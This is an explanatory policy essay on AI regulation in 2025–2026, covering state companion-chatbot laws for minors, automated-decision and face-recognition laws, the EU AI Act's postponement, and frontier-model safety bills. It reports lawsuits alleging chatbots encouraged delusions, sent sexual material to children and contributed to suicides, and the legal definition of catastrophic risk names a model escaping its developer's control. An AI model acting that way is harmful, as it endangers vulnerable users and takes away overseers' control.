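The best recent count of state companion chatbot laws is in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026). On September 1, 2026, laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. These are the eleven states that *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) had named in June, plus Hawaii.

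Laws on chatbots and minors reached twelve states, well short of half, in less than a year and a half. Election deepfake laws took about five years to reach that many. Support was also broad. Nebraska's single-chamber legislature passed its law 49 to 0, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) recorded it in April as the year's fourth.

Most chatbot bills still fail. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 of them in 34 states early in the year, and the group's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* later listed nearly 126 in 37 states. Ten states enacted their first companion-chatbot law in 2026, or about one law for every 13 bills, which is no better than the rate for AI bills in general. The comparison is rough because legislators in one state often introduce several versions of the same idea, and some of the bills concern other kinds of chatbot.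 Still, it suggests that these laws came quickly because many legislators tried to pass them, not because the bills passed more easily.

### What the laws require

All 12 laws require a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and to have a protocol that detects when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refers them to a crisis service. Oregon also requires the company to have a further response ready, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps talking about suicide after the chatbot has given a helpline number. That is a sensible addition, because a referral may not be enough. Google, which faces a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, says its Gemini chatbot had referred him to a crisis hotline.

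Ten of the laws, all except New York's first one and Rhode Island's, add duties towards minors. Companies must usually take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, to avoid rewards that keep a child talking, and to stop the chatbot from discouraging a child who wants to ask an adult for help. Connecticut instead bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of harms listed in the law. This is close to the test in the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

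New York adopted a second law on October 28, 2026 (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). It differs from SB 243 in what it regulates and who can enforce it.

| | California, SB 243 (2025) | New York, second law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Safeguards around the chatbot | A ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s |
| Rules for minors | Block sexual content; remind the child to take breaks | No posing as a real person with emotions or a relationship with the child; no flattery, sexual material or encouragement of secrecy |
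| Who can sue | An injured user | The state attorney general |
| What the court can order | The user's losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Damages, shutting down the chatbot, destroying data |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

A family in California can bring its own case, but the company's duties are light, and a court may find that the company met them even if a child died. The $1,000 minimum means little to one family, though it could add up in a class action. New York's duties cover how the product behaves, and losing a chatbot and its data would hurt a company far more than a fine would. But enforcement in New York depends on one official choosing to sue. Oregon's law, like California's, includes a right to sue.

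New York's wording may also cause trouble in court. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, praising a 12-year-old's essay might count as flattery. In September 2026, Newsom signed a California law that instead requires developers to assess a model's risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

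### Who wrote the definitions

The legal definition of a companion chatbot matters more than most of these duties. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI fits that description well, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT, the general assistant Raine used, does not. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions that cover any bot simulating human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or narrow functions.

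NPR found that technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the state bills, and that some laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to industry, and the bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely follow it. Companies that expect a law to pass anyway would rather help draft it than oppose it, and a 49–0 vote is easier to get when the firms with the best lobbyists have already protected their main products.

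Wilson's theory therefore holds in a weaker form. Organised opponents did not stop legislators from acting, but they often limited what legislators did. New York's second law and Connecticut's are exceptions. They also show that legislators remained interested after the first round of laws, contrary to what Schneider and Ingram's idea of symbolic laws for "dependents" would suggest.

### Congress

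Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act on chatbots (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue) in October 2025. It is separate from the seniors' fraud bill of the same name, although Senator Katie Britt is a lead sponsor of both. The chatbot bill would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that the committee did so despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The law firm Covington (2026) counted 17 cosponsors from both parties.

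The House took a milder approach in the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills it passed in June by 267 votes to 117. Its chatbot provisions resemble the most common state rules, with disclosure, a break after three hours of continuous use, and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026).

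The two chambers disagree mainly about social media. Senators want to legally require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, but the House left that duty out. This dispute over how far to hold Meta and Google liable is holding up chatbot rules that almost nobody in either chamber opposes. In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). By early December, none of these bills had become law. Any not enacted will expire in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

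### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead customers about a product. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also cover adults, including allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

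Besides money, Florida has asked for a court order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). No companion-chatbot law goes that far. If a judge granted even part of the request, a decades-old type of statute would have restrained an AI company more than any of the new laws. A settlement in which OpenAI agrees to particular safeguards is more likely. Private plaintiffs had also filed at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms by September 2026.

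### Why legislators acted quickly

Bereaved parents were probably the most important cause of this legislation. Garcia and Raine's parents testified before the Senate in September 2025, six weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and other parents were present when the committee approved it. In Colorado, Montoya's mother approached state legislators, and the state now has one of the broader laws. The parents also had unusually good evidence. Unlike most phone calls made with cloned voices, a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, so a parent can show a legislator exactly what the chatbot wrote to a child.

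Suicides happen one at a time and in private, so they fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. Lawsuits compensated for this by making each death and its transcript public at the same time. Setzer did not have a record company to fight for him, as Drake did, but his mother had a lawyer. That was enough to start a law, though not to control its wording.

Parenthood explains less about these bills than it seems to. Many legislators are parents, and the subject clearly moves them. Britt, the senator most associated with both GUARD Acts, has two school-age children. But legislators were also parents throughout the 2010s, when they did little about children's use of social media, and members without young children voted for these bills too. A larger repeat of Washington's study of legislators with daughters failed to confirm its findings, which is a reason not to assume that family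 life affects votes.

Parents and groups such as Common Sense Media did more, because they had spent years campaigning about social media and had bills, witnesses and friendly sponsors ready when chatbots arrived. Cairney and Zahariadis recommend this kind of preparation. Blumenthal said in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved* that social media had taught senators not to accept companies' assurances. President Trump's order against state AI laws also exempted child safety, though New York and California acted before the order.

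None of these causes involves harm to a legislator, so chatbots and minors are the clearest case so far of lawmakers acting quickly on an AI harm when they were not among its victims. The industry opposing these laws was also stronger than any that opposed election deepfake bills.

### Age checks, privacy and proof

The chatbot GUARD Act would require companies to verify every user's age, so an adult would have to prove her age before asking for a recipe. Companies would hold more identity documents or face scans, which thieves could steal. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reported that civil liberties groups also call the bill's language too broad. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media bills, where they don't work. Ambrose prefers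 transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Supporters can reply that a rule for minors means little if a child can get around it by typing a false birthday. Most state laws apply when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age check for pornography sites in 2025, but that ruling offers less support for age checks on chatbots, since most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read. Georgia's law seems the best compromise. It requires reasonable methods of estimating age, but only in proportion to the risk that a user will reach features that can generate sexual material.

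Parental controls raise a different privacy problem. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to a Senate bill on privacy grounds. A parent who manages the account may protect a ten-year-old, but a 17-year-old who is afraid of that parent loses a private place to ask for help. Legislators could reduce this harm by loosening the controls as children get older and leaving crisis information open to everyone.

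The causal evidence is weak. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether Character.AI's chatbots led to Setzer's death. Thousands of young Americans die by suicide every year, and so many teenagers now use chatbots that some of those who die will have confided in one even if chatbots have no effect. Loneliness or depression may also lead a child to turn to a chatbot. Nobody can count the children whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help, since they don't appear in lawsuits.

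This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A legislature doesn't need a study of suicide rates to forbid a company's chatbot from sending sexual messages to a 13-year-old or helping a child write a suicide note, because the transcripts show that conduct directly and it has no value worth protecting. But the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for everyone under 18 would take the product away from millions of teenagers, so its sponsors need evidence that companions harm teenagers on the whole, which a few terrible cases can't provide.

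## Automated decisions about jobs, credit, benefits and arrest

In an automated decision, software makes or strongly influences a choice about someone's job, loan, home, benefits or liberty. Laws on these decisions started early but have mostly been weak or short-lived. Illinois restricted one kind of hiring software in 2019. Colorado passed the first broad American law in 2024 and replaced it before any of it took effect. The victims are mostly job applicants, tenants, benefit claimants and criminal suspects, and seldom legislators, so the lawmaker-harm hypothesis predicts slow or weak laws. Wilson's theory predicts the same because employers and banks are well organised, and Schneider and Ingram's does because claimants and suspects have little power. The speed of these laws alone can't show which theory is right.

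### The documented harms

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people without using AI. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from people whose tax records suggested that they had under-reported their earnings. The software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 averaged A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

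In June 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Clerks could have done the calculations by hand, but they could not have sent out so many wrong demands without anyone checking them.

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to score childcare benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Its inputs included whether the claimant was a Dutch national. Officials demanded full repayment from thousands of families, often over small mistakes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The model was only partly to blame, because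 officials made the demands and applied harsh repayment rules.

The best-known hiring case involved a fixed rule. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English tutors. Its software allegedly rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Consumer Reports' *New Research* cites the case as one reason for concern about hiring software. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use, concerns more complex tools. In May 2025 a federal judge let applicants over 40 pursue it together but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

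The evidence on credit is more mixed. In 2019 couples complained that Apple's credit card gave husbands much higher limits than their wives. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people software has wrongly rejected. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, says applicant-tracking systems screen out about 27 million qualified Americans. But the Harvard study behind that figure estimated the number of "hidden workers", including people who had stopped looking for work, not the number software had rejected.

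Police face recognition uses a neural network to convert a face from, say, a shop's camera into a list of numbers. The software compares this list with those for a database of mugshots or licence photographs and returns the closest matches. It can return matches even if the person on camera isn't in the database, so the top result may be an innocent man who looks like the thief. If a detective then shows his photograph to a witness, the witness may well pick him because of that resemblance.

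Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after such a match and held him for about 30 hours over stolen watches. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. The Washington Post had documented eight such arrests by January 2025, most of them of Black people. The true number is probably higher, because suspects may never learn that software identified them. In 2019 the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the most accurate had much smaller gaps.

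### Lawmakers in the mugshots

Face recognition has also misidentified lawmakers, though only in demonstrations. In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the group had set the software's confidence threshold too low for police work. Members wrote letters and held hearings, but Congress passed no limit on police use of face recognition.

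California's legislature did act. The ACLU ran the same test on state legislators in August 2019 and got 26 false matches. One was Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had introduced a bill six months earlier to keep face recognition out of police body cameras. The test can't have prompted the bill, but it may have won votes for it. The governor signed the bill that October. The ban expired at the start of 2023 and legislators did not renew it, which suggests that any effect the false matches had on them wore off.

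San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, a year before any wrongful arrest linked to it became public. As with election deepfakes, the first law came before the first well-documented case. Progress since then has been patchy. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that bars police from making an arrest based on a match alone, and Detroit accepted a similar rule that year when it settled with Williams for $300,000. There is no federal law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* records that legislators there shelved three bills in 2026 that would have limited police access to potentially identifying data, such as location records from licence-plate cameras.

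### New York City's audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) lets an employer use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

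The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%) to the next stage. The women's impact ratio is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool unless someone sues under another law.

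Audits need to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit would probably have missed iTutorGroup's age limits. Software that applies a fixed age limit may not be covered at all, because the law is limited to processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.

Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without them weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may have used no such tool, and an employer largely decides for itself whether a tool influences its choices enough for the law to apply. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues could find only 116 published audits from the law's first 16 months.

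The city was no better at finding violations. In December 2025, after an audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reproduced in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), added that applicants often don't know that software is screening them. Applicants who don't know this can't complain about it, so an agency that waits for complaints will find few violations.

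Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns employers that the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC, has more money and staff. But even with better enforcement, the law requires employers to publish evidence of bias without requiring them to fix it.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was much more demanding. It required companies that made or used "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects protected groups. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed it to June 30, 2026.

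On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to stop the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including one that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The US Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

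Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A task force Polis had convened had already spent six months on a new framework, so the lawsuit did not start this effort. But the lawsuit weakened the position of anyone who wanted to keep the old act, because a court had frozen the act and the federal government was attacking it.

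| | The 2024 act, which never took effect | The 2026 act, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Software that uses personal data and materially influences a major decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No duty |
| Impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of wrong data, and human review where feasible | An explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and a right to request human review |
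| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) disagree on whether the change was a retreat. On most points it was. The new act keeps the rights that help an individual challenge a refusal, but drops the duties that could reveal a pattern across many decisions. A woman who gets an explanation for her own rejection can't tell from it whether the software rejects women more often than men.

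The new act probably covers more than the old one in one respect, because it applies to computation that produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, while the old one applied to AI. The new definition is more likely to include a crude formula like Robodebt's. This is an improvement, since fixed rules caused two of the best-documented harms.

### Illinois and California

Illinois and California have mostly extended existing civil rights law to cover AI. Illinois's 2019 law on video interviews required employers to tell applicants that AI would assess them and to get their consent. A 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bans employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race. It also requires them to disclose that they use AI. Rejected applicants can file a complaint with a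 state agency and then sue, which they can't do under Colorado's new act.

California's civil rights regulator issued rules in 2025 that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and make employers keep the relevant records for four years. The state's separate privacy rules will require many businesses either to let people opt out of automated decisions or to offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Those rules take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new act.

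The privacy rules are easy to avoid because, as IAPP explains, they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. An employer can stay outside them if a manager who understands the software's output reviews each decision and has the power to change it. That review could be a real safeguard, but a busy manager could also approve hundreds of rejections with little scrutiny. The rules also exempt most small businesses, while Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size.

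### The case against these laws

Businesses object most often to the cost. Crenshaw (2026) sent *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to Colorado's attorney general for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. He complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and would finish its rules only shortly before they took effect. He asked for a grace period of at least 12 months. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise isn't binding.

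Crenshaw has a point about timing, because a company can't build a human review process around rules it hasn't seen. But a long delay also gives opponents time to weaken the law, as Colorado's legislators had just shown. Publishing the final rules and then waiting a few months to impose fines would address most of the practical objection. Meanwhile, EPIC and other consumer groups pressed the attorney general for stronger rules.

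The U.S. Justice Department (2026) argued that the 2024 act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the objection fitted the administration's wider opposition to state AI laws.

The exemption for diversity was a weak point in the act. But the department's objection to preventing unintentional differences would also threaten much of American civil rights law, since Congress wrote that kind of liability into employment law in 1991 and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015. Colorado has in any case dropped the disputed duty, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new act.

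Opponents also argue that discrimination law already applies to software. *Pramana* says the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup established that older statutes cover AI hiring tools. But the case ended in a settlement, which doesn't establish what the law is, and the software applied a simple age limit that would have been illegal if a person had enforced it. The general point is still correct. Since the 1970s, for example, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, however they reach the decision.

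Older law works only if victims know what happened to them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found that the outcome depended partly on whether people could trace a tangible harm to a particular system. Institutions often responded by avoiding scrutiny or denying responsibility. A rejected job applicant usually gets an email that doesn't explain the decision. The woman who exposed iTutorGroup had to apply twice with different birth dates, and that kind of test is harder to run for race or disability.

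Federal enforcement has also become less reliable. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, the kind that machine-learning software is most likely to produce. Robodebt is another reason not to rely on existing law alone, because the government ran the scheme for four years even though it was unlawful the whole time.

The best reply is that new law should give people the information they need to use existing law. The sponsors of Colorado's 2026 act made this case, saying that people who lose a job or home to automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The argument also supports the audits that Colorado dropped, because individuals can't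 detect a statistical pattern on their own.

### Europe postpones one set of rules and adds another

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers, lenders, schools and police use to judge people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and banned AI "undressing" tools, which allows a close comparison between harms.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
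|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

Job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for protection, while the EU gave companies less than five months to prepare for the ban. The wait may be much longer for older systems. High-risk systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A benefits office could therefore keep using an old fraud-scoring model for more than three years.

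The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, before the scandal over Grok's images. The ban came later. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Negotiators agreed on the whole package on May 7, 2026, and it became law in July.

The ban covers tools intended to make such images. It also covers general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the company hasn't installed reasonable safeguards. The ban, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, would probably not cover Grok's bikini pictures, because it excludes images in which intimate parts stay hidden.

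The official reason for the postponement was that technical standards were late and many governments had not set up the authorities to supervise high-risk systems. This partly justifies the delay, because employers need to know how to test hiring tools for bias, and the standards are supposed to explain that. A ban on undressing apps needs much less preparation.

But politics also made the ban easier. Few respectable companies sell undressing apps, and the victims the regulation mentions are women and children. The high-risk duties would fall on employers, banks and software companies in every member state, and the regulation cites their compliance costs as a reason for delay. Wilson's theory fits this contrast well. Schneider and Ingram's also fits, because the people waiting longer for protection include benefit claimants and suspects.

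Harm to lawmakers explains less. Some European politicians, including Giorgia Meloni, have been victims of sexual deepfakes, so its influence on the deepfake ban can't be ruled out. But other bans in the AI Act took effect in February 2025, and the 2026 package left them in place. One forbids companies to build face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet, which protects ordinary people far more than politicians. This suggests that Europe acted sooner on some harms mainly because it could forbid a product that few businesses depend on, whereas hiring and credit software needs detailed rules that thousands of businesses must follow.

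## Catastrophic risk from the most capable models

Laws on catastrophic risk address harm that could reach anyone, including lawmakers, but most of that harm has not happened. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York followed in December. The lag is negative by the measure used for the other harms, as it was for election deepfakes, because legislators acted before any publicly documented case met their definition of a catastrophe.

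California's definition of catastrophic risk has become the usual one. It is a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses almost the same wording and adds help with cyber weapons.

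The definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides, because no single incident would reach the threshold. The federal bill also excludes lawful federal government activity and losses in share value, so an AI system that crashed the stock market might not count.

These laws apply only to frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. A model usually qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. At a thousand trillion calculations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about four months to do that many. President Biden used the same threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, and its duties for models above it have applied since August 2025.

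### California's veto and its second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that had passed the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

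Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it that August. They dropped a proposed new agency and criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Some of these changes responded to criticism from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

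Other companies remained opposed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom or the legislature to reject the bill, which Democratic state legislators had written.

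Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that a law aimed only at the largest models would give people "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised the bill for making developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

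Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

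SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. An early version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement a few weeks before passing the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the bill mainly made an existing practice compulsory.

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he signed, uses the same computing threshold. The objection matters less for a law that requires only disclosure, since a company that falls outside it avoids some paperwork rather than a safety test. But the bill he vetoed differed from SB 53 mostly in how much it required of developers.

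### New York and Illinois

New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators replace most of the text with wording close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

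During the bargaining, the industry was spending heavily on politics. A political committee whose funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state Assembly. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026. According to IAPP, the bill stands out for requiring independent audits, which California and New York had left out.

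### The bills in Congress

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

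Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, whose full title is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The duties increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies, over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
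| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a government-licensed organisation for continuous assessment |

The licensed organisation would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with enormous commercial benefits could pass this test while posing a considerable danger.

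If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model, even inside the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

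The bill has the same weakness that Newsom saw in SB 1047. It lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the bill would not cover that model unless Congress changed the law.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would use outside evaluators and override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, but it would make it harder for the government to stop a model. The table compares both bills with the state laws.

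| Law or bill | Status | Outside checks | Power to stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Annual audit | Developers could not release it; the attorney general could go to court |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | None required | None |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | None required | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Annual audit, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | Commerce can order a halt, and courts review it afterwards |
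| Anthropic's draft | Leaked October 2026 | Evaluators who register but need no licence | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |

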